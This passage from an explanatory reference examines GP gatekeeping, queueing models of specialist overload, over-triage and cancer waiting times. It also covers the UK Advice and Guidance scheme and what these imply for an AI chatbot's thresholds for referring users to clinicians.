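GPs' reluctance to test or refer patients doesn't seem to explain every difference in cancer survival between countries. *General practitioners' clinical decision-making in patients that could have cancer* reports a survey of 427 GPs in the Baltic and Nordic countries, who read about patients with a cancer risk between 1.2% and 3.6%. The Baltic GPs were more likely than the Nordic GPs to order a key test or refer the patient, yet one-year survival is lower in the Baltic states.

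Sripa and colleagues found no other link between gatekeeping and delayed referral. They point out that nearly three quarters of English cancer patients who saw a GP in 2002 and 2014 got a referral after one or two consultations. More than a quarter needed three or more, and the delay does not always begin at the first visit. One study in the earlier review found that people with direct access got a melanoma diagnosis sooner, though their tumours were no less advanced.

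The researchers who compared the 19 countries called themselves "strong advocates" of gatekeeping in their reply to the letters. Their later article, *A differentiated approach to referrals from general practice to support early cancer diagnosis*, suggests that GPs in some countries had become too reluctant to refer early, and that tests were slow or rationed. Both problems can be fixed without abolishing gatekeeping. Denmark introduced faster routes to cancer diagnosis between 2007 and 2009 and kept its GPs as gatekeepers (*Diagnostic intervals before and after implementation of cancer patient pathways*). Survival then improved, but lead time could explain some of the improvement (*Prognostic consequences of implementing cancer patient pathways in Denmark*).

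The cross-country evidence is too weak to show that gatekeeping causes deaths among people with cancer. But both that evidence and the lower mortality at English practices that refer more are good reasons to look for delay in any system that puts a step before the specialist.

### The case for and against gatekeeping

Defenders of gatekeeping argue that specialists are scarce. If GPs manage the cases they can, specialists have more time for complex ones, and patients who need a specialist are more likely to reach the right one. They add that GPs protect patients from care they don't need. A specialist knows much more than a patient about which treatments are worthwhile, and can profit from recommending more treatment. *Shared decision making between patient and GP about referrals from primary care* presents the GP as a check on this, because a GP can judge the recommendation and doesn't sell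 the treatment.

Supporters also defend gatekeeping as fair. Greenfield and colleagues cite European evidence that it reduces inequality, since better-off people use specialists more when access is open. But people with money can also pay to get around gatekeeping. About 11% of people in the UK had private medical insurance when the paper was written, and some of those policies may have let them skip the NHS queue.

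Some GPs dislike the word "gatekeeper". Whitaker (2016), in *GPs are much more than gatekeepers*, complains that it makes people picture the real health service as lying behind the GP, and wonder whether a nurse or a computer algorithm could control access to it instead. On this view, GPs are valuable because they know the whole person. The evidence on screening fits this view fairly well, as does the group practice where removing the gatekeeping rule changed so little.

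Critics of gatekeeping argue that a patient who has to persuade a GP may lose time and has less say over their own care. Patients tend to be less satisfied under gatekeeping, especially when a doctor refuses a referral request, although the difference can be small. In one American study, 67.1% of people who needed authorisation were satisfied with their choice of primary care doctor, compared with 70.8% of those who didn't.

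GPs may also have conflicting interests. Greenfield and colleagues described payments to British GPs for cutting referrals, including referrals for suspected cancer. But MDDUS's *GP gatekeeping offers mixed benefits* reports that the chair of the Royal College of GPs later said, after Sripa and colleagues published their review, that money plays no part in how British GPs act as gatekeepers.

Greenfield and colleagues want health services to loosen gatekeeping gradually and measure the results. They report that letting people with muscle and joint problems refer themselves has reduced waiting times, costs, and long-term pain and disability. In *Two GPs debate Labour's recent plans to reconsider GPs' gatekeeper role*, Gerada makes a similar case from experience. After sorting thousands of online requests, Gerada concluded that a GP who only passes patients on is "a very expensive secretary",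 and that doctors underestimate patients' ability to know what they need.

Advocates of gatekeeping and advocates of direct access often have different patients in mind. Someone with a sore knee usually knows which service they want, and a physiotherapist can safely see them first. A person with tiredness and weight loss may have no idea which specialist to choose. Allowing self-referral for the first kind of problem and using a generalist for the second has better support than applying either direct access or gatekeeping to every problem.

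### A chatbot as first contact

We cannot predict a chatbot's effect from the reductions in specialist visits and hospital stays in the trials, because the gatekeepers in those trials could refuse a referral and arrange other treatment. Users can ignore a chatbot at no cost, as German patients could ignore their GP after 2012. If an insurer made members consult an AI before it would pay for a specialist, the AI would be a real gatekeeper, and the evidence on delay and dissatisfaction would apply much more directly.

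A chatbot's users can still see a doctor if they distrust its reassurance. This option is least useful when the chatbot is wrong and convincing, because someone with a brain tumour who believes the reassurance has no reason to use it.

In a gatekeeping country, a chatbot also adds a filter in front of the GP. Suppose it sends 80% of people with a serious illness to a GP, who refers 60% of them at the first visit. If everyone follows the advice, only 48% get a referral at that stage, compared with 60% if they had all gone straight to the GP. The chatbot could still help if it brings in people who would otherwise stay at home, for example because they don't want to bother their doctor. To find out which effect is larger, a developer would need to know what users would have done without the chatbot.

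Being the first point of contact doesn't automatically provide the benefits of a regular doctor either. A chatbot that treats every conversation as new won't notice that a user is overdue for cervical screening or has mentioned the same cough three times since spring. A chatbot with access to the user's records could notice both, even without the power to block a referral.

An AI's referral threshold should also depend on which clinician the user would see next. In England, "see a doctor" normally means a GP, who refers about one consultation in 20, so a needless visit usually takes up one short appointment. Where patients book specialists directly, as in China, the same advice can take up a specialist's time because no generalist sees the patient first. For the same symptoms and risk, a chatbot should have a lower threshold for sending a user in England to a GP than for sending a user in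 China to a specialist.

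## Models and observations of overloaded specialists

A needless referral takes up time the specialist could spend on another patient. This has almost no effect on other patients while there are open appointments, but once the specialist is nearly fully booked, it can make many of them wait longer, including some who are seriously ill.

### How a queue forms

In the simplest model of a queue, patients arrive at random at a clinic that sees them one at a time, in order of arrival, and some take longer than others. The average time a patient spends waiting and being seen is:

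**1/(capacity − arrivals)**

If a clinic can see 10 patients a day and gets 8 referrals a day, patients spend an average of half a day waiting and being seen. The average rises to 2 days at 9.5 referrals a day and to 10 days at 9.9.

Patients have to wait even when the clinic has spare capacity overall, because they sometimes arrive in bunches and the clinic can't use yesterday's idle hours to see them. The closer the clinic is to full, the fewer idle hours it has to clear each bunch.

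Now suppose a chatbot sends the clinic one more patient every ten days:

| Referrals a day | Average time per patient | Total delay to other patients from each extra referral |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 days | 2 days |
| 9 | 1 day | 10 days |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 48 days |
| 9.8 | 5 days | 490 days |

In the third row, one extra patient every ten days raises arrivals from 9.5 to 9.6 a day and the average time from 2 days to 2.5. The other 95 patients who arrive in those ten days each wait half a day longer, or about 48 days in total. The extra patient spends only 2.5 days in the queue, so nearly all the delay falls on other people. These are long-run averages for a clinic that stays this busy. A real clinic has several doctors and an appointment book, which changes the figures, but waits still rise steeply as the clinic fills up.

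Economists call such harm to others an externality. *Minimizing the externalities variance* (Jacobovic and Levering, 2023) describes one remedy, which is to charge each customer for the loss they are expected to cause everyone else, based on how much time they need. *Externalities in queues as stochastic processes* (2022) shows that the expected delay to others rises more than in proportion to that time, so a patient who needs a double appointment is expected to cause more than twice the delay. A vague referral that takes the specialist twice as long to work out therefore causes especially long delays for other patients in a busy clinic.

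### Sorting by urgency

Hospitals reduce this problem by seeing urgent patients first. The table shows the same model's results for a clinic that gets 9.5 referrals a day and always sees waiting urgent patients first, without interrupting an appointment.

| Share marked urgent | Average time for urgent patients | Average time for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 days | 2.2 days |
| 50% | 0.3 days | 3.7 days |
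| 90% | 0.8 days | 13.2 days |

When one patient in ten is urgent, sorting cuts the wait for urgent patients from 2 days to a few hours and lengthens the wait for the others very little. The average wait across all patients is still 2 days, so shortening one patient's wait lengthens someone else's. Marking more people as urgent slows the urgent queue slightly and the routine queue a great deal. The people in most danger are those with a serious illness who have been marked as routine. In the Spanish endocrinology audit, which is close to the middle row, doctors marked 46% of in-person referrals as priority, more than half of them wrongly.

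*Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) simulated AI triage in the outpatient department of an Indian district hospital, using 368 synthetic patients. The AI moved about 111 patients per session from low urgency to a higher level. With a fixed number of doctors, this improves care only if the patients who move up need to be seen sooner than those they overtake.

### The price of scarce capacity

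The threshold formula can also count the delay to other patients against referral. In the earlier example, a specialist's time counted as 5 and a missed case as 100, so the chatbot should refer anyone with more than a 5% risk of serious disease. If the delay to others counts as w on the same scale, the threshold becomes (5 + w)/100.

Suppose that delaying one patient by one day does 0.1 units of harm, a thousandth as much as missing a case. At 8 referrals a day, w is 0.2 and the threshold rises only slightly, to 5.2%. At 9.5 referrals a day the threshold rises to 9.8%, and at 9.8 referrals it reaches 54%. The 54% threshold would not last, because a chatbot that applied it would refer far fewer people, which would shorten the queue and lower w again. The best threshold is the one that remains best after the queue has adjusted to it.

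*Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) models a gatekeeper who diagnoses each customer's problem and then either tries to solve it or refers the customer to a specialist. The harder the problem, the less likely the gatekeeper is to solve it. The firm's best referral rate therefore depends on the costs of treatment by the gatekeeper and by the specialist.

The firm, unlike the gatekeeper, does not know how hard each problem is. Shumsky and Pinker show that a bonus based only on the referral rate does not always lead to the best result, and that the firm may also have to pay the gatekeeper for the number of customers handled. A gatekeeper paid only for avoiding referrals might, for instance, spend too long on hard problems while other customers waited. A hospital that buys a chatbot is in a similar position. It can count the patients the chatbot refers, but it can't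 easily tell how many of them the chatbot should have handled itself.

Wang and Rachev's *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models an AI that gives each task a risk score and either decides the task itself or refers it to human reviewers. A referral costs the reviewer's fee plus the increase in future costs from adding one more task to the queue, which Wang and Rachev call the shadow price of capacity. The AI should refer a task when the expected cost of deciding it alone is at least this total. Wang and Rachev prove that the shadow price never falls as the queue gets longer, so the best threshold for referral never falls either. The AI should therefore keep some borderline cases on a busy day that it would refer on a quiet one.

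Wang and Rachev also consider what should happen when the AI becomes less reliable, for example because the cases have changed since its training. Its errors then do more harm, which is a reason to refer more cases. But if the problem is likely to last, reviewers will soon be busier, so there is also a reason to save their time by referring fewer. The threshold for referral should fall if the harm from errors matters more than the reviewers' time, and they argue that it usually does in fields such as healthcare, where a missed case is far more harmful than a delay.

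A patient could reasonably object to a rule that sends a headache for a scan on Tuesday but not on Friday. One answer is to cap the risk the AI may keep, however long the queue is. Wang and Rachev show that if cases above the cap arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, no policy can both enforce the cap and stop the queue from growing forever.

Suppose 12 people a day have a risk above 3% and the clinic can see 10. The queue then grows by 2 people a day, or about 500 over a year of 250 working days, and adjusting the AI's threshold can't prevent this without breaking the cap. The health service has to hire more staff or turn people away. It could also add a cheap test before referral, like the animal-naming test for headache, if the test would bring enough people below 3%.

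Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers never make mistakes, even when the queue is long. If overworked reviewers make more errors, referring borderline cases on a busy day is even worse.

### Queues shared by chatbots and people

When people are waiting to see a human gatekeeper, the gatekeeper has a reason to refer the current case quickly, but a queue for the specialist is a reason to keep it. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, include both queues in a model of a help desk. A staff member works through a list of possible solutions and decides after each failure whether to try another or transfer the customer to an expert. The best decision depends on both queues and on how many solutions the staff member has already tried.

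A chatbot can talk to an almost unlimited number of people, so only the expert's queue should affect its decision to refer. Dada and colleagues' numerical examples suggest that adding a chatbot does not necessarily reduce the number of human staff a firm should employ, and can instead make it worthwhile for those staff to give each customer better service.

The agent in this model can make a "warm" transfer, explaining the customer's problem to the expert first, or a "cold" one, with no explanation. In a survey by Dada and colleagues, customers preferred warm transfers even when they took longer. Other customers wait while a human agent makes a warm transfer, but a chatbot can write a summary without delaying anyone else.

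A developer rarely knows in advance which cases a chatbot will resolve or how long people will take to handle the rest. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, designed a policy that learns both. Every task goes to the chatbot first, and the policy decides how much computing to use on it. More computing makes success more likely but costs more. Tasks the chatbot fails to resolve join a queue for a human, and the policy also chooses which kind of task the human does next. The policy starts with optimistic estimates for the chatbot and the human, corrects them with experience, and uses more computing on the chatbot when the human's queue is long.

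Montanari and colleagues prove that the policy's total shortfall against the best policy for someone who knew everything from the start grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of tasks, so the shortfall per task shrinks towards zero. This result requires the human's queue to be manageable. If one task arrives every minute and the human has a 30% chance of finishing a task in any given minute, the chatbot has to be able to resolve at least 70% of tasks.

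In this model, the chatbot's failures are visible at once, so they always reach the human and the policy always learns from them. That is more realistic for password resets than for headaches. When a chatbot wrongly reassures someone whose headache is caused by a brain tumour, the conversation looks like a success. A policy that learned from such conversations would overestimate how well the chatbot handles headaches and send even fewer of them to a doctor.

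### Over-triage and deaths after bombings

The clearest cases of overload come from disasters. Frykberg and Tepas (1988), in *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut*, pooled published reports on 220 bombings with 3,357 casualties. They defined over-triage as the share of people sent to hospital who were not critically injured, and found that it averaged 59%. Of the 1,339 people who survived the blast itself and whose injuries could be graded, 251 were critically injured. All 31 who later died were among those 251.

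When Frykberg and Tepas compared the major bombings, the death rate among the critically injured rose linearly with over-triage. Differences in over-triage statistically accounted for about 85% of the variation in death rates (r² = 0.845). The natural explanation is that people with minor injuries took up surgeons and beds that the critically injured needed.

*Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong, 2007) tested this explanation in a simulation. Casualties passed through triage to a limited number of emergency bays and operating rooms, and the critically injured became more likely to die the longer they waited. Over-triage was associated with more deaths, fewer deaths or a mixture, depending on why it had risen. In every scenario, the number of critical patients relative to the hospitals' capacity to treat them mattered more than over-triage did.

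To see how this can happen, suppose triage staff label 80% of critically injured patients as critical, along with 20% of everyone else.

| Situation | Casualties | Critically injured | Labelled critical | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 32 | 50% |
| Fewer critical injuries | 100 | 5 | 23 | 83% |
| More minor injuries | 400 | 20 | 92 | 83% |
| Staff label people more readily | 100 | 20 | 59 | 68% |

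If the hospitals can treat 30 people at once, the second situation is safer than the first, because all 23 people get treated immediately, even though over-triage has risen to 83%. The third has the same over-triage rate, but 16 critically injured people compete with 76 others for treatment. In the fourth, staff recognise 19 of the 20 critical patients instead of 16, but those 19 compete with 40 others. Whether that saves lives depends on how quickly the hospitals can treat all 59.

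Frykberg and three other surgeons replied in the same journal (Armstrong, Hammond and colleagues, 2008). They objected that the simulated casualties arrived in an orderly sequence, which almost never happens. The simulation also tied each emergency bay to an operating room, though few critical casualties need surgery, and used a triage method meant for the scene of the attack instead of the hospital door. They added that staff triage patients repeatedly in practice, so they can catch early mistakes later. They contrasted the simulation with a graph of 14 attacks and disasters, in which deaths rose with over-triage, and pointed out that the simulation itself produced more deaths when over-triage came from additional minor injuries.

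In their reply, Hupert and colleagues accepted that last point but said the relationship was nonlinear and depended on the number of critical casualties per treatment bay. They argued that concentrating on over-triage could obscure other causes of death.

Hupert and colleagues make the stronger case about what over-triage measures. The graph in the reply supports them, since hospitals in the four most recent events tolerated over-triage better than those in the ten earlier ones. Something other than over-triage must have changed, and Armstrong and colleagues say they don't know what. The original correlation also can't show that over-triage causes deaths, because a larger or more chaotic attack could raise both. But a simulation can't show how many real patients have died because of over-triage, and nobody in the dispute denies that enough extra patients will overwhelm a hospital. The simulation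 and the simple queue both suggest judging an AI's referrals by how many people they add relative to spare capacity, rather than by the percentage that turn out to be needless.

### Waits at cancer clinics

Overload at a cancer clinic is slower and less visible. *Under utilisation of the 2-week wait initiative for lung cancer* examined waiting times before and after England introduced its fast track. Before the change, 84% of all patients were seen within two weeks. Afterwards, every fast-track patient was seen within that time, but the share among patients referred by the ordinary route fell to 75.5% in the first year and 60.9% in the second, as the number of urgent referrals grew. The median wait for a first hospital visit, across all patients, rose from 7 days to 9.

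Only 1% of those urgent referrals in the first year and 4% in the second failed to meet the official criteria, so patients can delay one another even when nearly every referral is appropriate. Some of the people who wait longer will have cancer, because more than 40% of cancers in England are still diagnosed by routes other than the fast track.

Faster first appointments can also shift delays to later stages of care. Robinson, Bell and colleagues (2003), in *Effect of the UK government's 2-week target on waiting times*, studied 5,750 women with breast cancer at 19 hospitals in southeast England. After the target was introduced, the median wait for a first appointment fell from 13.6 days to 12.3, but the median wait from that appointment to treatment rose from 21.4 days to 24.1. The study only compared waits before and after the target, so other changes over those years may have contributed.

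The pandemic cut referrals to one British breast clinic by 28%, from 1,564 in 2019 to 1,122 in 2020, according to *A Single-Center Audit of Symptomatic Breast Cancer Patient Referrals*. The share of patients seen within two weeks rose from 72.2% to 98.7%, and the clinic found 77 cancers, compared with 76 the year before.

The audit is better evidence that fewer referrals shorten the queue than that all 442 missing referrals were needless. At a 3% risk, they would have included about 13 cancers, and the number of cancers at a single clinic can easily vary by that much from one year to the next. Some women with cancer may also have stayed at home.

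These are differences of days, and how much harm a few days' delay does depends on the disease. A casualty who is bleeding may not survive an hour's wait. Hayes, Meacock and colleagues (2023), in *How do family doctors respond to reduced waiting times for cancer diagnosis*, note that bowel cancers generally grow slowly, while people with lung cancer tend to have symptoms only at a later and more urgent stage. For both, survival is far better when doctors find the cancer at the earliest stage than at the latest, so the main danger is a delay long enough for the cancer to advance. Hayes and colleagues also cite evidence that slow diagnosis has lasting effects on patients' distress and quality of life.

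### How doctors respond to queues

Emergency doctors seem to refer more borderline patients when they are busy, whereas the models recommend referring fewer when specialists are busy. Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes (2017), in *Gatekeeping under Congestion*, studied seven years of visits to the emergency department of a large British teaching hospital, where doctors decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. They counted an admission as avoidable if the patient left within 24 hours with no treatment on record, and a discharge as wrongful if the patient came back within seven days and was admitted.

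For each standard deviation increase in the department's crowding, avoidable admissions rose by 7.7% and wrongful discharges fell by 3.3%, though the evidence for that fall is weaker. With less time to examine each patient, the doctors were less sure who was ill, so they admitted more people to avoid the worse mistake of sending a sick patient home. This makes sense for each patient, but it fills beds with people who don't need them just when the hospital is likely to be short of them. *Gatekeepers at Work* (2016) found that busy midwives in a maternity hospital similarly referred more of their complex cases to doctors.

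Intensive care staff behave in the way that is optimal in the models. Freeman and colleagues cite studies in which the staff of full units blocked admissions and discharged patients early. More patients then had to come back, but the beds went to the people who needed them most. Intensive care staff can see when their unit is full, whereas an emergency doctor mostly sees the crowd in the waiting room.

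The British hospital had a partial solution to its avoidable admissions. Doctors who couldn't decide whether to admit a patient could send them to a small unit where a senior emergency doctor had up to 24 hours to decide. Freeman and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 patients who went there, the unit prevented 93 avoidable admissions and 12 wrongful discharges. It also worked better than moving its staff and beds back into the main department would have. An AI service could similarly send its unclear cases to a nurse or GP who has time to ask more questions, and send only its clear ones straight to a specialist.

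GPs seem to respond to specialists' queues. In 2017, five English hospital trusts tested a new standard, under which patients urgently referred for suspected cancer should get a diagnosis or an all-clear within 28 days. Hayes and colleagues weren't sure how GPs would react to shorter waits, since they might refer more people to rule out cancer quickly, or might feel safer trying other explanations first.

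At the three trusts that concentrated on bowel cancer, the share of patients who waited more than two weeks for a first appointment fell by 3.9 percentage points relative to other hospitals. Bowel referrals from practices that sent all their suspected cancer patients to those trusts rose by 10.8% relative to practices that sent none. Hayes and colleagues estimate that the same improvement across England would add 35,731 referrals a year. At the two trusts that concentrated on lung cancer, waits did not improve, and lung referrals fell by an estimated 10.5% on the same comparison between practices.

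The bowel result is more convincing than the lung result, although it was not statistically significant in the first year alone. The lung result depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, lung referrals had risen by 26% at practices that sent any patients to the pilot trusts and by 6% elsewhere. The study counted referrals, not diagnoses, so it can't show whether the extra bowel patients had cancer.

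If GPs do refer more people when waits are short, new capacity partly fills up again. Hayes and colleagues cite a study of ordinary outpatient care in which waits fell after hospitals expanded and later returned to their original level. GPs also hold back some patients when waits are long, which keeps queues from growing without limit. A chatbot without information on local waits would keep referring people at the same rate however long the queue became. Giving it that information would help, but would also make it less likely to refer people in areas with poor services. Requiring it to refer anyone above a set level of risk would protect the people most likely to be ill.

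Local hospitals may also explain some of the apparent differences between GPs. Burton, O'Neill and colleagues (2020), in *Contribution of primary care organisation and specialist care provider to variation*, analysed five years of fast-track cancer referrals from 6,379 English practices. The local health area accounted for 21% of the variation in referral rates. It also accounted for 31% of the variation in detection rates after adjustment for referral rates, compared with 18% for practice characteristics. Where several areas shared one main hospital trust, the trust accounted for 63% to 69% of the variation between areas.

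Burton and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects the hospitals' capacity, the way they apply the referral criteria, or local habits. Capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the local area mattered more for detection rates than for referral rates. Still, the finding complicates the earlier evidence that patients live longer at practices that refer more. If a hospital has plenty of scanners and short waits, its GPs could be more willing to refer, and their patients could also be treated sooner. Some of the longer survival would then be due to the hospital.

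### When the receiver stops paying attention

Overload can lengthen a specialist's queue, and it can also lead clinicians to stop reading their messages. Hospitals see this with prescribing software, which warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and unusual doses. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings, usually because they already know about the risk or because it doesn't matter for that patient. After enough irrelevant warnings, they may also dismiss one that matters, a problem known as alert fatigue.

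Dismissing alerts can be reasonable. If the burden of checking an alert is 5 units and the benefit of catching a real problem is 100, checking is worthwhile only when more than 5% of alerts are real. An AI that referred all 1,000 people in the first example in this reference would catch every real case, but only 40 of its referrals, or 4%, would be right. A clinician who couldn't tell the referrals apart would have no reason to open any of them, so nobody would benefit from the AI's detection.

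Most clinicians would not go that far, but indiscriminate deferral can lose its advantage even if they don't. The more selective AI in that example referred 120 people, 24 of whom needed help. If the clinician reads those messages carefully and recognises 90% of the people in need, about 22 get help. To match this, a clinician who receives all 1,000 messages would have to recognise at least 54% of the 40 people in need while reading more than eight times as many messages.

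This danger is greatest where the receiver can dismiss a case with one click, as with a flagged scan or a message from an office agent. A developer can reduce it by interrupting people only for the most serious cases and putting the rest in a ranked list. The developer should also measure how many referrals the receiver acts on, because a count of referrals sent would not show whether people had stopped reading them.

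### Harms to the person referred

A needless referral can harm the patient even when the specialist has plenty of time and reads every message. In England, nearly 3 million urgent referrals for suspected cancer each year are for people who turn out not to have it, but who spend days or weeks wondering whether they do. For some of them the all-clear is worth the worry, especially if they were already afraid. But someone who asked a chatbot about paracetamol may not have feared cancer until the chatbot mentioned it.

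The tests also have drawbacks. Investigating a bowel symptom may mean a colonoscopy, which is unpleasant and carries a small risk of injury. Scans can reveal things nobody was looking for. In the earlier study of head scans that primary care doctors requested, about 386 patients had a finding that probably didn't matter, or nine for every significant tumour. Some of them may have had further scans and appointments because of it.

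People also lose time and money. The chatbot in the earlier headache example sent 9,990 people without a tumour to a doctor for every 60 with one. If each person without a tumour lost half a day, together they would lose about 5,000 days, or 83 for each tumour found. The visit is free in England, but in the United States many of them would also get a bill.

A needless referral can do these harms even when there is no queue, so the best threshold never falls to zero just because specialists are idle. The harms also vary more from person to person than the cost of a specialist's time does. An hourly worker without insurance may lose a day's pay and owe hundreds of dollars for a scan, while someone else loses only an afternoon. A chatbot can ask about pay and insurance before it recommends a visit, and can suggest a cheaper way to get the same answer if there is one.

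## Studies of routing: which human should receive the case

Once an AI has decided that a case needs a human, it still has to choose which one. The person with the headache could go to a pharmacist, a GP, an optometrist, a neurologist or an emergency department. These differ in what they can do, how quickly they can see someone, and how many other patients need them.

Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) is an economic model of how a firm should divide knowledge among its workers. Learning to solve a type of problem is expensive, so front-line workers should learn to solve the common problems and a few experts should learn to solve the rare ones. Workers pass the problems they can't solve to the experts, who spend their time only on those. Firms need these layers because it is often hard to tell in advance who can solve a problem; otherwise, each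 problem could go straight to the right person.

For referral, this suggests sending each case to the least scarce person who can resolve it. Suppose a GP appointment costs g, a specialist appointment costs s, and the GP can resolve a share q of the cases. The others reach the specialist late, and the delay does harm D to each of them. Sending everyone to the GP first then costs g + (1 − q)(s + D) per case, while sending everyone straight to the specialist costs s. Starting with the GP is better when:

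**q > (g + D)/(s + D)**

If a specialist appointment costs four times as much as a GP appointment and delay does no harm, seeing the GP first is worthwhile as long as the GP resolves at least a quarter of cases. If the delay does harm equivalent to the cost of 20 GP appointments, the GP has to resolve 88% of cases, and if the harm is equivalent to 100 appointments, 97%. Seeing the GP first is therefore the wrong choice in an emergency, and someone with a sudden, severe headache should skip the GP.

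It also fails if the GP doesn't recognise which cases are too hard, because those patients never reach the specialist. And it does little for a patient who already has a diagnosis, such as someone with epilepsy who has a neurologist and is having more seizures.

### Asking a specialist without sending the patient

An e-consultation takes less of a specialist's time than an appointment, so it can be worthwhile even if it often fails to settle the matter. If answering a question takes a third as long as seeing the patient, asking first saves the specialist time when it avoids more than a third of appointments.

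Díez and colleagues cite a study of endocrinology questions sent through Champlain BASE, a Canadian service. The study reported that 44% of face-to-face appointments were avoided and that 62% of the primary care providers got new or additional advice. They also cite a review of e-consultations for diabetes, which found shorter waits and lower costs but mixed effects on patients' blood sugar.

San Francisco's public hospital went further with a programme called eReferral, in which a specialist reads every request before anyone books an appointment. The specialist can accept the patient, ask for more information, or advise the referrer on how to manage the case. In *Evaluating electronic referrals for specialty care at a public hospital*, Kim-Hwang, Chen and colleagues (2010) asked specialists about new patients who were referred on paper or through eReferral. Surgeons found it hard to identify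 the reason for 38.0% of paper referrals, compared with 9.5% of electronic ones. For medical specialists, the figures were 19.8% and 11.0%. The survey covered only patients who got an appointment, so it can't show what happened to those whose doctors got advice instead.

England runs by far the largest scheme of this kind, Advice and Guidance. Rolewicz, Bagri and Scobie (2026) counted nearly 2.2 million requests from April to November 2025 in *Will specialist advice and guidance reduce the waiting list for planned care*, an analysis for the Nuffield Trust think tank. About 49% were "diverted", meaning the patient did not join the waiting list. According to Pulse, GPs sent around 318,000 requests a month in early 2026, and almost 135,000 (roughly 42%) were diverted in January.

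Some diverted requests don't save an appointment. Diversions rose by 18% (about 160,000) in a year, but referrals rose too, by 3%. Rolewicz and colleagues suggest that some diversions did replace referrals while underlying demand grew faster, and that others involved patients the GP would never have referred anyway. If half the diverted requests involved such patients, 100 questions would avoid only about 24 appointments. Answering them would then save no specialist time overall if each answer took a third as long as an appointment.

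GPs also received £20 per request during those eight months, at an estimated cost of £43.5 million. The payment did not noticeably speed up the scheme's growth, and the government has since moved it into practices' core funding. Requests grew mainly in specialties that already used the scheme heavily, such as dermatology and neurology. They remained uncommon in orthopaedics and ENT, where many patients wait longest. This suggests that some problems don't suit a written answer.

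Patients get an answer much sooner when a specialist can give it in writing. Most requests for written advice receive a first response within two working days, according to *Electronic patient record systems* (2026), a report by HSSIB, England's health safety investigator. About 15% take more than ten days, though, and some take months. By contrast, the BMA's *NHS backlog data analysis* gives a median wait of 12.2 weeks for patients waiting to start hospital treatment in September 2026.

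### When the answer doesn't come

HSSIB describes several cases in which the scheme contributed to harm. In one, a GP asked for neurology advice about a man with epilepsy who was having repeated seizures. After a month without a reply, the GP sent an urgent referral, which nobody responded to for over six weeks. The man had a seizure at home and died. The coroner noted several factors in his care, including both delays.

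In another case, a GP repeatedly tried to refer a patient with suspected skin cancer, and each time a specialist looked at a photograph and sent back advice. More than six months later, a specialist saw the patient and diagnosed melanoma, which had become more advanced by then. In a third case, a urology department turned a question about blood in a patient's urine into a referral, then accidentally cancelled it. No one told the GP or the patient, and six months later the patient was diagnosed with womb cancer.

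Nobody knows how common such cases are. GPs sent over 8.5 million requests between 2023 and 2025. Staff formally reported few incidents, but clinicians described many more to the investigators. HSSIB also did not examine the harm done when more patients instead wait months for an appointment. Most of the clinicians it spoke to supported the scheme where it was well run. Rolewicz and colleagues found no systematic evaluation, though NHS England told Healthcare Management that it had commissioned one for publication this year (*Patient harm and delays found in advice and guidance investigation*).

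The melanoma case shows how a source of advice can come to control who gets referred. Guidance from NHS England mentioned diverting at least 25% of referrals in ten busy specialties by March 2027, and Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE rows back on controversial target* reports that NHS England retreated after accusations of rationing. NHS England now says that GPs should have a way to refer a patient if they still think it appropriate after getting advice. HSSIB found local systems that had in effect removed this option, and some specialists told its investigators that the choice between advice and an appointment was theirs.

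GPs complained that advice to "treat and re-refer" didn't say how long to treat or how bad the symptoms should get before re-referring. Specialists complained that some requests contained a patient's entire record but no clear question.

An AI that sends questions to clinicians would face the same problems, but it could follow up unanswered questions better than a busy GP does. Some GPs send themselves reminders to chase unanswered requests. Software can set a deadline for every question, based on how dangerous a delay would be, and refer the patient if no answer arrives in time. It could also check that the referral still exists. HSSIB's *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (2026) warns that patients can disappear from the worklists in England's electronic referral system.

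### Second opinions, forms and quotas

Most attempts to change what doctors refer have been less ambitious. *Interventions to improve outpatient referrals from primary care to secondary care* (Akbari, Mayhew and colleagues, 2008), a Cochrane review, included 17 studies that met its standards for rigor. Sending doctors guidelines alone had no effect, and neither did telling them their referral rates. Guidelines worked better when doctors also had a form to fill in for each referral (four of five studies) or when specialists took part in the teaching (two of three).

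One trial tested something close to what an AI could do with an uncertain case. Kinnersley and colleagues had GPs who were considering a referral send the patient to another GP in the same practice first. Of 173 patients with known outcomes, the second GP judged that 109 (63%) needed an immediate referral. Within a year, 30 of the other 64 went to a hospital specialist anyway, 13 of them in the specialty the first GP had been considering. The second opinion therefore avoided a referral for the remaining 34 patients, about one in five of the total, but required 173 extra GP appointments. Patients who saw a second GP were more likely to be satisfied than those who went straight to hospital.

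By the formula above, if a specialist's time is worth four times a GP's and delay does no harm, a second GP would have to resolve 25% of cases for the extra consultation to be worthwhile. In the trial, 37% of patients avoided an immediate referral, but only 20% avoided one for the whole year, which is slightly below the threshold. Whether the trial supports sending patients to a second GP first therefore depends on whether the 30 later referrals were for new problems or for ones the second GP had misjudged.

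Another study gave each practice a number of appointment slots based on its size. Referrals fell by 22% over 18 months, while those in the comparison group rose by 6%. Like nearly all the organisational studies in the review, it counted only referrals, so the patients who missed out may have been the ones who needed a specialist. Better routing can mean more referrals, as in a trial where specialists visited practices to teach GPs about indigestion. Those practices referred more patients than the others, and a higher share of their endoscopies were appropriate (62.5% against 50.8%), though a flaw in the statistical analysis makes such differences look more certain than they are.

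### Why written questions look better than referrals

In the Spanish endocrinology audit, Díez and colleagues judged 77.5% of e-consultations adequate, compared with 63.1% of in-person referrals from primary care and 54.4% of those from other hospital specialists. They used a different standard for each route, so these rates don't show that e-consultation makes doctors refer better or that specialists refer worse than GPs. An e-consultation passed if it asked a clear, relevant clinical question with enough information to answer it. An in-person referral from primary care also failed if primary care could have managed the condition, which is the kind of case that suits a written question.

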